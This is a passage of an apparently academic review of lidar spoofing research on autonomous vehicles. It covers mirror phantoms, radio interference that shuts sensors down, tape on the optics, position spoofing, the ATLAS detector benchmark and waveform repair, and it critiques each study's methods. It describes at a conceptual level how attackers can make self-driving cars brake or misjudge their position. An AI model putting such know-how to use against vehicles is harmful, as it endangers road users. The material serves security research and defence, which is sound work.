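As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of lidar spoofing on a public road. Sato and colleagues point out that people who want to harm a robotaxi can throw a rock at it, but they think spoofing might appeal to someone who wants to discredit the technology. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. The spoofing light is invisible, and most lidars discard the shape of each echo and keep only the distance, so a company might record a spoofed stop as an ordinary sensor fault.

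## Mirrors, electromagnetic interference and false positions, 2025 to 2026

The experiments described so far all used an outside source to send light into the lidar's receiver. Newer studies have produced false point clouds by redirecting the lidar's own light or by disturbing its circuits with radio waves. Other new studies still use a laser spoofer, but aim to mislead the software that works out where the car is.

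### An echo by way of a mirror

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, placed flat mirrors near a road. Unlike a matt surface, a mirror sends nearly all of a lidar pulse in one direction. If the redirected pulse hits another object, some of the light scatters back to the mirror and from there to the lidar. The lidar times the whole trip. If the mirror is at distance *d*₁ from the lidar and the object is at distance *d*₂ from the mirror, the light travels 2(*d*₁ + *d*₂), and the lidar reports

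*d* = *ct*/2 = *d*₁ + *d*₂.

Suppose the mirror is 5 m away and reflects a wall 7 m from it. The light travels 24 m in 80 ns, so the lidar reports a distance of 12 m. It calculates the position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, which puts the point 7 m behind the mirror. The same happens to every beam that the mirror reflects onto the wall, so the points form an undistorted mirror image of the wall. The phantom can't be nearer than the mirror, just as a relay can't create a point nearer than itself.

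The road tests used a Kia Soul with an Ouster OS1-128 lidar. The car ran the driving system Autoware with CenterPoint, a neural-network detector, whereas the self-driving vehicle in Sato and colleagues' 2025 trials had only a clustering program. Mirror tiles at the corner of a junction reflected a nearby structure. The detector reported an unknown object with two tiles, a vehicle at 65% confidence with four, and a vehicle at 74% confidence with six.

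The car then drove itself towards the junction at 8 km/h. It stopped for the phantom in every "successful attack", but Yahia and colleagues don't say how many attempts failed. The mirror's angle affected when the phantom appeared. In one arrangement the car stopped well before the turn, and in another it braked abruptly with the phantom only a few metres away.

The team also hid a traffic cone 4 m in front of the stationary car by standing a mirror between them. The lidar would have detected an ordinary board, but with the mirror it received reflections of the road, and Autoware marked the space as free. This is plausible because a level road reflected in an upright mirror looks like more level road. The gap check from *You Can't See Me* would probably not detect the mirror, since the sector still contains points. The team didn't let the car drive itself towards the hidden cone, so this result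 covers only perception.

### A collision in simulation

The only collisions in the mirror study happened in the driving simulator CARLA. In all three mirror arrangements the team lists, a simulated car braked from about 25 km/h to a standstill in roughly one second, and the car behind ran into it. A simple car-following program controlled the car behind and reacted too late, so the crashes depended on that program as well as on the phantom.

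The simulation also relies on formulas that can't be right as printed. Yahia and colleagues fitted them to their road measurements to predict where a phantom would appear. For a mirror 5 m away at an angle of 30°, one formula puts the phantom at about 4.6 m, in front of the mirror, which their own path-length equation rules out. Their formula for the sideways offset contains tan 2θ, where θ is the mirror's angle. This term is infinite at 45°, one of the angles they tested, yet they report a near-perfect fit there.

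The simulator then scatters false points at random around the predicted centre, without keeping them on the lidar's beams or removing the true points behind them. Although the team took its inputs from a real sensor, the simulation is closer to a digital perturbation than to a sensor-model test, and the road tests are much better evidence.

### Recognising a reflection

Yahia and colleagues tried one defence, a thermal camera. In the scene with the hidden cone, the mirror appeared as a cool rectangle against the warm road. Where the lidar reported a phantom car, the thermal image showed nothing warmer or cooler than the surroundings. They give example images but no detection rate, and note that contrast may be poor on hot days. A parked car that has cooled to the temperature of the road could also lack a clear thermal outline, so an autonomous vehicle shouldn't dismiss a lidar detection just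 because nothing shows up in the thermal image.

They also propose "light fingerprinting", in which a neural network would use the strength and width of each echo, rather than coded pulses, to recognise light from a mirror-like surface. Nobody has built this, and it may work less well than they suggest. In the phantom attack, the pulse scatters off an ordinary wall before it returns, so its echo may resemble one from any other wall.

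In a related attack, a reflective surface creates an empty patch instead of an image. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues use materials that remove lidar points to imitate the shadow behind an object. They tested the effect at 1 to 14 m and report a 100% success rate for their defence, BB-Validator. The 2020 defence Shadow-Catcher treats an empty region behind a detection as evidence that the object is real, so artificial shadows weaken one of its assumptions.

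### Radio waves in the circuits

*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used electromagnetic interference, which enters the measuring chain behind the optics. Wires inside a lidar can act as unintended antennas, so outside radio energy can add a voltage to the signals they carry. The team disturbed the receiving circuit, the monitoring sensors and the device that tracks the scanner's motion.

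The added voltage in the receiving circuit shifted the peak of a genuine echo, which changed the measured distance by up to about 10 cm. Stronger interference could swamp the echo so that the lidar recorded no point. This resembles the saturation attack of 2017, except that the overload comes from radio waves instead of light.

The monitoring sensors measure temperature, supply voltage and the like. During an attack, the temperature reading of a Velodyne VLP-16 jumped between −200 °C and 150 °C, when it should have been about 40 °C. A lidar that detects a fault may discard its measurements as invalid. To distinguish this response from an overloaded receiver, the team slowly reduced the interference. In some tests the points came back gradually, as a recovering receiver would be expected to behave. In others they came back all at once, which suggests that the lidar had stopped detecting a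 fault.

Interference with the third part, an optical encoder that tracks the motor's rotation, could shut the lidar down. During the attack, the VLP-16's reported speed fell from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute, and the lidar switched itself off until someone restarted it. The shutdown is a safety feature, because a laser that stops scanning may shine on one spot for too long. But an outsider who can trigger it can use it as an attack, much as *You Can't See Me* exploited the minimum-range filter.

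The team tested five lidars. The table shows the protections that Jin and colleagues list for each, and the effects they observed.

| Sensor | Coded pulses | Timing randomisation | Distance errors | Missing points | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | No | No | Yes | All | Yes |
| RS-16 | No | Yes | Yes | All | No |
| RS-Bpearl | Yes | Yes | No | Some | No |
| RS-M1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes |
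| RS-M1P | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No |

Every sensor lost points, including the three with both protections. Those protections help filter the light a lidar receives, but they can't correct a false temperature reading. The older RS-M1 shut down, but the RS-M1P did not. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models handle serious faults better, though their tests may have missed the RS-M1P's weak point.

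They also injected more than 16,000 false points into the VLP-16, in a ring around the sensor, and called this five times the previous laser record, which they took to be 3,000 points. But Sato and colleagues had reached about 6,500 with a laser on the same model, so the new result is about 2.5 times theirs if the sensors turned at the same speed. On the VLP-16 and RS-16, they could also arrange false points in the shape of a pedestrian. Timing randomisation should prevent an attacker from producing a chosen shape, so the RS-16's timing may vary too little to provide that protection.

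### What the interference did to detection

The small distance errors had little effect on detection. Jin and colleagues simulated them on the KITTI dataset by moving each point along its beam by up to 10 cm, and all five detectors they tested kept more than 92% of their average precision. Detectors that also used a camera generally did better than those that used lidar alone.

Missing points were more serious. In outdoor tests with the VLP-16, the attack hid a car from PointPillars at distances of up to 5.5 m. With the lidar on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h, it hid the attackers' car in 436 of 500 frames when they followed the vehicle and in 167 of 200 when they waited at the roadside. Each set of frames came from only five runs, so these success rates are less certain than if the frames were independent.

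The main limitation of this attack is its short range. It needs less precise aiming than a laser, but the shutdown required a distance of 50 cm or less, so the attacker would have to be right beside the vehicle. Sato and colleagues' laser worked at 110 m. Jin and colleagues did not test a commercial self-driving car, where other sensors and safety systems might change the outcome. They recommend shielding, filtering unwanted frequencies in the circuits and stricter electromagnetic tests for lidars, and they reported the vulnerabilities to the manufacturers.

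### Tape over the sensor

A group from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* in August 2026 at VehicleSec, a symposium on vehicle security and privacy. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker puts a particular tape over the lidar or camera. This requires physical contact, but both sensors are usually within reach from outside the car.

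The name suggests that the tape bends the light passing through it. If so, the lidar measures the distance roughly correctly but gets the direction wrong, because it infers direction from where its own mechanics aim the beam. Ordinary spoofing has the reverse effect. A bend of 1° would move an object 30 m away about half a metre to the side. Sensor models that change only a point's distance along its beam can't represent this sideways shift.

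An inspection before each trip could find the tape, so this attack is easier to prevent than one from the roadside. There is little sign so far that criminals use such methods. According to the programme in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), keynote speaker André Weimerskirch noted that confirmed automotive security incidents were still largely limited to vehicle theft and chip tuning.

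### How a car loses its place

Self-driving cars also use lidar to find their own position, often to within centimetres. In scan matching, the software compares the latest point cloud with the previous ones or with a stored map, and looks for the movement that best lines them up. It chooses the shift and rotation *T* that

minimise Σ *e*(*Tp*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is a point in the new scan and *e* is its distance, after the movement, from the matching point or surface in the old one.

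Suppose a car moves forward by 1 m between two scans. Eighty points on buildings match this movement, but 20 points on a false wall stay at the same distance from the car, as if it had not moved. A least-squares fit estimates the movement *x* by minimising 80(*x* − 1)² + 20*x*², which gives 0.8 m and puts the car 20 cm behind its true position. The next scan can add another 20 cm. Real programs reject points that fit badly, so a few false points usually cause a smaller error.

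The position error that spoofing causes also depends on the surroundings. If buildings stand on all sides, the software can match the scan using the points that the spoofer doesn't reach. In an open area, the few useful landmarks may all lie in the same direction. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for this vulnerability. In its simulations with the program KISS-ICP, a false wall caused an average position error of 0.6 m in the least vulnerable places and 16.7 m in the most vulnerable.

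Nagata and colleagues suggest that operators use a threshold of −1,000 on the score to decide where a robot needs more sensors. They write that errors stayed low below this value for every program and attack. But their table shows an average error of 7.7 m for KISS-ICP in the group just below the threshold, so an operator who relied on it could miss a dangerous place.

They then used a real spoofer against a moving ground vehicle with a Velodyne VLP-32c. The table gives the error in the estimated position for three scan-matching programs.

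| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency removal | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Injection | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's headline figure of at least 4.2 m applies only to removal, but even the smallest error in the table is far larger than 0.29 m. An earlier estimate cited in the paper found that a deviation of 0.29 m takes a car to the lane line on a local road. The table's errors are in the calculated position, and do not show how far a vehicle drove off course. The team also limited the lidar's range to 50 m to make some parts of the route more vulnerable, and none of the three programs used other sensors.

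Injection caused larger errors than removal in simulation, but smaller errors in tests with real light. The simulation overstated the attacker's control by assuming a complete false wall, when the real spoofer could fill only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 rows.

### Moving walls and an inertial check

Nagata and colleagues hoped that inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, would make positioning more resistant to spoofing. *D-SLAMSpoof* tested this by targeting three programs, two of which, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine lidar with inertial data. Its false wall keeps its shape but changes its distance from the lidar, so successive scans appear to show a movement the vehicle never made.

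A simulated attack counted as successful if the position error reached 3 m. In recordings of a university campus, the moving wall succeeded in 87.2% of trials on average and a stationary one in 22.8%. Indoors, with real light and a VLP-16 lidar, the moving wall succeeded in nearly 100% of trials against all three programs. But the indoor trials were 100 repeated runs of each program on recorded data, with different random settings, so they are weak evidence of how often a new attack would work. The attack also works only on lidars that fire predictably, and timing randomisation or pulse fingerprinting may prevent it.

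The same study proposes a defence called ISD-SLAM. In FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, the lidar and inertial data contribute to a single estimate, which a convincing false match can pull off course. ISD-SLAM calculates the vehicle's motion separately from inertial sensors or wheel rotation, then compares it with the lidar-based estimate:

*D* = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂

*E*₁ measures the disagreement in direction, *E*₂ measures the disagreement between the wheel speed and the lidar-estimated speed, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights. When *D* exceeds a threshold, the system discards the lidar-based position and continues from the inertial data alone. After the attack, it restarts scan matching and joins the new path to the old one.

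In two simulated test sequences, 96% of ISD-SLAM's alarms were correct (precision) and it detected 97% of what it should have (recall). It also prevented the sudden growth in position error. The team has not tested the defence on a moving vehicle under a real attack, and says that choosing the weights for an unfamiliar route remains difficult.

Inertial navigation can replace lidar only briefly because its errors accumulate. If the estimated distance is wrong by 1%, the error reaches 0.29 m after 29 m, or about two seconds at 50 km/h. Two seconds may be long enough to slow down, but a car couldn't safely rely on inertial navigation throughout a long attack. ISD-SLAM also assumes a constant velocity when it joins the two paths, so braking or turning between them could leave an error.

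### Beyond injected pulses

A test that models only injected pulses would miss some of these cases entirely and others in part.

| Case | Where the error enters | What a pulse-only test would miss | Do timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The path of the lidar's own light | Reflected images and false free space | No |
| Radio interference | The sensor's circuits | False fault readings and shutdown | Not reliably |
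| Tape on the sensor | The optics | Points in the wrong direction | Probably not |
| Position spoofing | The receiver | The position error, if the test scores only object detection | Yes, against injection; less reliably against removal |

A mirror defeats these protections because they check whether an echo comes from the lidar's own pulse, and a mirror's reflection does. The reflection has the right wavelength and code, and the lidar times it from when the pulse left. The mirror would also preserve the random strength ratio in Nonaka and colleagues' chip, since it weakens both pulses by the same factor. Occasionally skipping a pulse, as Petit and colleagues proposed, would not reveal the mirror, because without a pulse there is no reflection. An FMCW lidar should have the same problem, since the reflected light still matches its own sweep, though Yahia and colleagues tested only a pulsed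 sensor.

Checking detections for consistency over time may not help much, because the image of a stationary wall in a fixed, flat mirror stays in one place as the car moves, just as a parked car would. Yahia and colleagues suggest adding lidars at other positions on the vehicle. A second lidar that scans the same mirror would detect the phantom in the same place, but one that can scan past the mirror's edge would show that the space is empty.

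## Simulated spoofing benchmarks and waveform repair in 2026

By 2026, researchers had measured spoofing on many sensors, but most had run the resulting data through PointPillars and other detectors designed before 2021. In June 2026, Zhang, Panse and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology released *ATLAS*, a benchmark that tests newer detectors against simulated injection and removal in recorded traffic. It uses continuous driving sequences, so it can also test detectors that combine several frames.

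### How ATLAS builds an attack

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Dataset, which Waymo collected with its own cars and lidars. Zhang and colleagues use 195 drives of about 20 seconds each, at ten frames a second, which gives about 39,000 original scans. They made twelve attacked versions of this set, six for injection and six for removal, which together contain more than 460,000 point clouds.

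Each drive alternates between 32 clean frames and 32 attacked ones, or 3.2 seconds of each. The longest memory among the tested detectors is also 32 frames, so a detector's history is clean when an attack begins and contains only attacked frames by the end.

The program makes a phantom from the lidar points of a real vehicle elsewhere in the dataset. It places the points 15 to 20 m ahead of the car and up to 3 m to either side, rotates them by up to about 11°, sets them on the ground and adjusts their brightness to suit the distance. In one version, the phantom keeps its position relative to the car, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other, it stays at one spot on the road, and the car approaches it as it would a parked vehicle. The three difficulty levels use phantoms of 100 to 200, 300 to 500, and 500 to 1,000 points.

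The program then applies ray casting, which works out what each beam would hit. It sorts the real and false points into 64 rows and 2,651 horizontal directions, and compares the distances within each beam. If a beam hits a wall at 30 m and the phantom has a point at 18 m, the program keeps the false point and deletes the wall point. In 1% of such cases it keeps the wall point too, as a second echo. If the beam's only real return comes from a van at 12 m, the program deletes the false point. If the beam has one real return in front of the false point and another behind it, the program keeps the false point and deletes the return behind it. This is a considerable improvement on Adv-LiDAR, whose patterns left the true points in place behind the phantom.

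To simulate a removal attack, the program picks a real vehicle, tracks it from frame to frame and deletes points in a wedge centred on it, 16° tall and 10° to 60° wide. The share of points deleted, taken from hardware measurements by Sato and colleagues, ranges from 100% for a 20° wedge to 90% for 50° and 60° wedges. In some frames the simulated spoofer fails to fire, with a probability that depends on the distance to the target.

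### Nine detectors

Five of the nine detectors process one frame at a time. CenterPoint dates from 2021, CenterFormer and DSVT are later designs based on transformers, PHiM processes the scan in slices, and LoGoNet adds camera images. The other four also use earlier frames. CenterPoint-4f merges four scans into one, MSF uses four or eight frames, and PTT keeps the boxes from the last 32 frames.

In the table, clean accuracy is mean average precision on Waymo's stricter setting, which counts even objects with very few points. The other columns give attack success rates. The injection column is for a stationary phantom with 500 to 1,000 points.

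| Detector | Frames used | Clean accuracy | Injection | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LoGoNet | 1 | 68.6 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
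| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Injection succeeded most often against MSF-8f, at a rate of 0.54. When the attack used only 100 to 200 points and the phantom moved with the car, the success rate was no higher than 0.14 against any detector.

The near-total success of the 20° removal is weak evidence about the detectors, because at that width the program deletes every point in the wedge. A 4.5 m car more than about 13 m away fits inside 20° even when seen from the side, which leaves a lidar detector nothing to detect in the current frame. The 60° wedge is more informative because it leaves a tenth of the points, or about 50 on a car that had 500. PTT still found half of its targets at that width.

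Injected phantoms barely change an ordinary accuracy score, because each attacked frame has one phantom among many real objects. MSF-8f's score fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, though it accepted more than half of the phantoms. Filtering by confidence would not help much. For most detectors, at least a fifth of the phantom detections had a confidence above 0.7, and real vehicles that were still detected after a removal attack had much lower confidence than usual. A stricter threshold would therefore discard some real vehicles along with the phantoms.

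LoGoNet's camera input gave no clear protection against injection. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model uses images to enrich the lidar data and does not check whether the camera shows an object where the lidar does.

### Better detectors or longer memories?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with higher clean accuracy resist removal better and injection worse. However, the *R*² of 0.87 they report (1 would be a perfect fit) is between the detectors' rankings for injection and their rankings for removal. Clean accuracy is a weaker predictor, with the figures in the table giving an *R*² of about 0.55 for injection and about the same for the 60° removal.

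The number of frames separates the detectors more clearly than accuracy does. Injection succeeded at rates of 0.32 to 0.37 against the single-frame detectors and 0.45 to 0.54 against the multi-frame ones. DSVT is almost five points more accurate than CenterPoint-4f, yet it accepted fewer phantoms and missed more hidden vehicles. When the phantom moved with the car, however, DSVT was nearly as easy to fool as CenterPoint-4f (0.28 against 0.29), so accuracy may have some effect of its own.

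The four multi-frame detectors are also closely related, because MSF-4f, MSF-8f and PTT all refine initial boxes from CenterPoint-4f. If CenterPoint-4f detects a phantom object, the other three start with a box around it. The pattern across the nine detectors therefore depends heavily on this one shared network.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing CenterPoint with its four-frame version. Adding frames raised clean accuracy from 65.7 to 69.1 and injection success from 0.32 to 0.45, but lowered the success of the 60° removal attack from 0.77 to 0.59. The detector is more likely to accept an object that persists through several frames, whether it is real or false.

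These detectors still rely mainly on the newest frame. In the 40° removal test, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of targets when only the current frame was under attack and about 90% when all four were. Its miss rate fell to about 15% as soon as a clean frame arrived, although the other three frames were still corrupted. PTT's miss rate fell just as abruptly, from about 85% to 10%, with 31 attacked frames in its history. This reliance on the newest frame speeds recovery, but it also means that a long clean history only partly protects a car when an attack begins.

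### Objects pasted into training scenes

Zhang and colleagues propose that a common training method, ground-truth sampling, is a cause of the vulnerability to injection. Before training, the program cuts the points of labelled cars, pedestrians and cyclists out of the recordings and stores them. During training, it pastes randomly chosen objects into other scenes to give the network more examples. According to *Real3D-Aug* (2022), the method appeared with the detector SECOND, and it discards a pasted object that collides with another but ignores visibility and occlusion.

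A pasted object can break the same rules as a spoofed one. *What You See is What You Get* (2019) shows a trailer inserted behind a wall that should have hidden it. The paper uses ray casting to correct such scenes, either deleting the hidden object or removing the part of the wall in front of it. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) warns that moving objects to new distances, so that dense ones end up far away or sparse ones nearby, could teach a network that point density doesn't depend on distance.

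Sun and colleagues found in 2020 that detectors accept a half-hidden car even when nothing is in front of it. Pasting may help explain this, because it shows the network half-hidden cars, labeled as real, in scenes without the objects that hid them. *Real-Aug* (2023) provides a little evidence that more realistic placement helps. In its examples, the detector reports fewer false objects, although these were ordinary errors and not spoofed phantoms.

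ATLAS is an awkward test of this explanation because its phantoms mostly obey occlusion. If a phantom perfectly copied a car's lidar points and correctly hid the background, a good detector should report it regardless of how the detector was trained. Pasting matters only to the extent that the phantom contains an error the detector could have learned to notice.

### Latent Occupancy Tracking

To investigate the cause, Zhang and colleagues built Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT), a small network that they attached to the front of PHiM. It predicts which parts of the scene should contain something, then averages the prediction with what the lidar reports:

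*X*_final = 0.5 *X*_current + 0.5 *X*_forecast

If a cell's occupancy is 1 in the lidar data and 0.2 in the forecast, the cell is assigned 0.6. LOT removes cells with low values before object detection.

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if errors accumulating in memory caused the vulnerability, checking the data at the start should help. They trained PHiM with and without LOT on 5% of the Waymo training data and tested both versions on 20% of the attacked data.

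| Test | PHiM | PHiM with LOT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| Injection, moving phantom, easy | 0.064 | 0.099 |
| Injection, moving phantom, medium | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Injection, moving phantom, hard | 0.282 | 0.275 |
| Injection, fixed phantom, easy | 0.092 | 0.122 |
| Injection, fixed phantom, medium | 0.244 | 0.302 |
| Injection, fixed phantom, hard | 0.317 | 0.323 |
| Removal, 20° | 0.999 | 0.999 |
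| Removal, 60° | 0.868 | 0.823 |

LOT slightly reduced removal success and slightly increased injection success in five of the six tests. The average increase is 2.4 percentage points, slightly below the 3 points Zhang and colleagues state. They don't report repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

They argue that errors building up over time are unlikely to be the only cause of the increase, since the attack is confined to a single frame and LOT filters the data before detection, so they see the result as support for the pasting explanation. But the experiment never varies the pasting, and neither the main results nor the appendix includes a detector trained without it. The obvious test is to train the same detector with and without pasted objects and compare how many phantoms each version accepts.

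LOT's results also don't rule out the idea that memory of earlier frames made MSF and PTT more vulnerable, because LOT has no such memory. According to the appendix, it forecasts from neighbouring slices of the same scan. A simpler reading of the table is that LOT made PHiM better at finding cars, as its clean accuracy suggests, including false ones.

In the abstract, the team says it traced the vulnerability to pasting. In the discussion, it says only that the method "may bias" detectors towards accepting inserted objects, which is the claim the evidence supports.

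### How physical is the benchmark?

ATLAS is a sensor-model test because it limits its changes to what its model of the lidar and the attacker allows. Zhang and colleagues describe it as physically grounded, but several parts of the model don't match the hardware results.

The injection attacks require chosen-pattern injection, which worked only on the old VLP-16 in the 2024 study of nine lidars. Waymo's lidar is proprietary, and nobody has published a spoofing test on it. If it has effective timing randomisation or pulse fingerprinting, an attacker couldn't create these phantoms. The results show how detectors would respond if the sensor failed in this way, but not how likely a Waymo car is to encounter such a phantom.

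ATLAS also leaves out the placement errors measured in 2024, of about 10 cm from point to point and 35 cm from frame to frame. The random turn and offset don't replace them, since the program chooses both once per attack and then keeps the phantom's shape and path perfectly steady. The omission matters most for the central finding about multi-frame detectors. CenterPoint-4f overlays four scans, so a phantom that shifted by tens of centimetres between scans would be blurred. It might be less convincing than the steady phantom in ATLAS, but nobody has tested this.

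In other respects the benchmark makes the attacker too weak. The ray casting deletes any false point that lies behind every real return in its beam, as if the false echo had to travel through the van at 12 m to get back from 18 m, but a spoofer's light goes straight to the receiver. On a sensor that keeps the strongest echo, the false point at 18 m could replace the van's point, which is how the 2021 removal attack worked. ATLAS therefore leaves out most phantoms placed behind real cars, such as those that got past CARLO in Hallyburton and colleagues' tests.

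CenterPoint examines each frame separately, so a phantom's movement can't affect it. Yet at the hardest level it accepted 10% of the phantoms that moved with the car and 32% of the stationary ones. The difference must come from how the phantoms look in single frames. A stationary phantom reaches its position 15 to 20 m ahead of the car only in the last frame of the attack. If the car drives at 10 m/s, the phantom starts about 31 m further away, at 46 to 51 m, with the same stored set of points.

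At that distance, the back of a real car would intercept roughly 100 of the lidar's beams, but the phantom has at least 500 points. The published ray-casting rules cover conflicts between false and real points, but not between two false points in the same beam. If the program keeps every false point, some of these phantoms are denser than any car the sensor could record. In that case, part of the higher success rate could be an artefact of the simulation.

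The removal rates may not generalize, because they come from a stationary indoor test of Hesai's AT128. Sato and colleagues obtained very different rates from another Hesai sensor, the XT32.

| Width of sector | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT128 | 97% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| XT32 | 97% | 96% | 78% | 58% | 47% | 38% |

A car with 500 points would keep 50 in a 60° attack on the AT128 and 310 in the same attack on the XT32. With 310 points left, most detectors would probably still find it. Zhang and colleagues used only the AT128's rates, and no public evidence shows which of these sensors Waymo's resembles more closely, if either.

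When ATLAS simulates high-frequency removal, it deletes points, but the real attack moves many of them to random distances along their beams. These scattered points might confuse a detector further or reveal the attack to an entropy-based check. The benchmark can't test either possibility.

Zhang and colleagues leave validation against real spoofing hardware to future work, and say it is needed to confirm their ranking of the detectors.

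### What the 0.7 threshold does to the scores

An injection in ATLAS succeeds if a detected box overlaps the phantom's box with an IoU of at least 0.7. A removal succeeds if no detected box overlaps the real vehicle's box by that much. A removal therefore also counts as successful if the detector misses the vehicle for reasons unrelated to the attack, or finds it but draws a box too inaccurate to reach the threshold.

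If a detector places the box for a 4 m car 1 m too far forward, the IoU is 0.6. A benchmark that requires a higher IoU counts this as a missed detection. It therefore scores the injection of a phantom car as a failure, although the vehicle might well brake for it, and scores a removal attack on a real car as a success, although the detector has reported an obstacle in nearly the right place.

This may produce some of the trade-off that ATLAS reports. Suppose that two detectors react identically to every attack, but one places its boxes 0.5 m off and the other 1 m off. The more precise detector has an IoU of 0.78, so it is counted as fooled by phantoms and resistant to removal. The less precise one gets the opposite result. Waymo's accuracy score for vehicles also requires an IoU of 0.7, so detectors with better clean scores tend to draw more precise boxes. Results at a looser threshold would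 show how much of the trade-off remains, but Zhang and colleagues don't report any.

The threshold also makes the injection rates hard to compare with earlier ones. The 2024 simulations counted any overlap, and undistorted phantoms fooled detectors 80% to 100% of the time. The much lower rates in ATLAS therefore do not show that newer detectors are safer.

There is no table of how often each detector misses the same vehicles without an attack, so it isn't clear how many of the removal successes are ordinary misses. A plot of the attack over time starts at zero on clean frames, but it's unclear from the text whether the detectors had found every target or the count only begins with the attack. Ordinary misses could matter a good deal at 60°, where the success rates are between 0.50 and 0.77, but they hardly matter for the 20° wedge, where no points remain.

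The scoring counts only frames in which the simulated spoofer fires, so a success rate of 1.00 does not mean that a vehicle disappears from every frame. The firing probabilities are supposed to come from the 2025 road trials. Zhang and colleagues cite a table of injected points, but presumably meant the table of removal success by distance. Averaged over the six speeds, removal success was about 46% at 20 to 30 m. If the spoofer fires in 46% of frames and succeeds every time it fires, the vehicle disappears from only 46% of all frames.

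That figure is the share of frames in which Apollo's detector missed a pedestrian, not a true firing rate. At that distance, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time without any attack. ATLAS thus bases how often a spoofer fires at vehicles on one detector's ordinary errors with pedestrians.

### What a point cloud throws away

Once a removal attack has deleted or scattered the points, a detector can at best guess what was there. In April 2026, two months before ATLAS, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, by Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, described a way to recover the points. Their system, PULSAR-Net, works on the signal inside the lidar before the sensor reduces it to points. Most earlier defences could only detect an attack or reject false objects.

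The full waveform is the strength of the returning light at each moment after a pulse leaves. Yoshida and colleagues use data with 800 values per measurement, one per nanosecond, which covers distances up to 120 m. A point cloud keeps only the distance and brightness of the chosen peak.

Jamming, which here means high-frequency removal, leaves the true echo in the waveform. Suppose a car 30 m away produces an echo at 200 ns, and a stronger false pulse arrives at 130 ns. The lidar picks the stronger peak, reports a point at 19.5 m, and discards the car's echo. Yoshida and colleagues tried two standard noise filters on jammed point clouds, and neither could restore an object, because both can only delete points.

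PULSAR-Net compares waveforms from lasers that fire at the same moment, because a single waveform doesn't show which peak is false. The attacker's light covers the whole lidar, so all the active receivers record the same false pulses at the same times. The true echoes usually arrive at different times, because the lasers hit objects at different distances. If four lasers hit a road at 12 m, a car at 15 m, a sign at 24 m and a wall at 40 m, their true echoes arrive at 80, 100, 160 and 267 ns. A peak at 130 ns in all four waveforms is probably the attacker's.

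Simultaneous laser firing only limited the shapes an attacker could inject in the 2024 attacks, but PULSAR-Net uses it as the main clue to which light is spoofed.

A simple approach would be to average the waveforms and subtract the average from each. This works badly, because it leaves traces of the false pulses that still register as points, and it also weakens the true echoes. PULSAR-Net instead uses a neural network that labels every moment of every waveform as background, true echo or attack pulse. It then blanks out the attack pulses:

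*repaired*(*t*) = *received*(*t*) × (1 − *M*(*t*)),

where *M*(*t*) is 1 for an attack pulse and 0 otherwise. The highest remaining peak gives the distance. In the example, blanking out the pulse at 130 ns leaves the echo at 200 ns, and the point returns to 30 m. If a false pulse happens to coincide with the true echo, the network may blank out both.

### Training on invented waveforms

No public driving dataset contains waveforms from a jammed lidar, so Yoshida and colleagues made them from ordinary recordings in KITTI and nuScenes. For a point at distance *d* with brightness *i*, they drew a smooth pulse at the time when its echo would have arrived:

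*L*(*t*) = γ*i* · exp(−(*t* − 2*d*/*c*)²/(2σ²))

Here γ converts the recorded brightness to a signal strength, and σ sets the width of the pulse. They then added simulated attack pulses and noise, giving the same attack pulses to all lasers that fired together. Each dataset supplied 1,000 jammed scenes for training and 100 for testing, with the attack covering 90° in front of the car. To make the task harder, they simulated more pulses than known attacks use and randomized the pulses' strength and timing.

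The simulation simplifies the receiver in ways that may help the network. It adds the true and false light together, but a real photodetector's output levels off when the light is too strong. In the 2017 saturation attack, the true echo never registered, so the network would have had nothing to recover. The team also chose γ so that the attack nearly always worked while the true echoes stayed detectable. Because the original recordings give one distance per beam, the simulated waveforms lack the extra echoes that rain, glass or the edge of an object would add.

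The next table gives detection accuracy for 25 lasers firing together, as mean average precision.

| Test data and detector | No attack | Jammed | After averaging | After PULSAR-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, PointPillars | 69.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 64.0 |
| nuScenes, CenterPoint | 72.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.1 |
| KITTI, PointPillars | 57.5 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 48.3 |
| KITTI, PV-RCNN | 74.8 | 0.0 | 41.1 | 56.1 |

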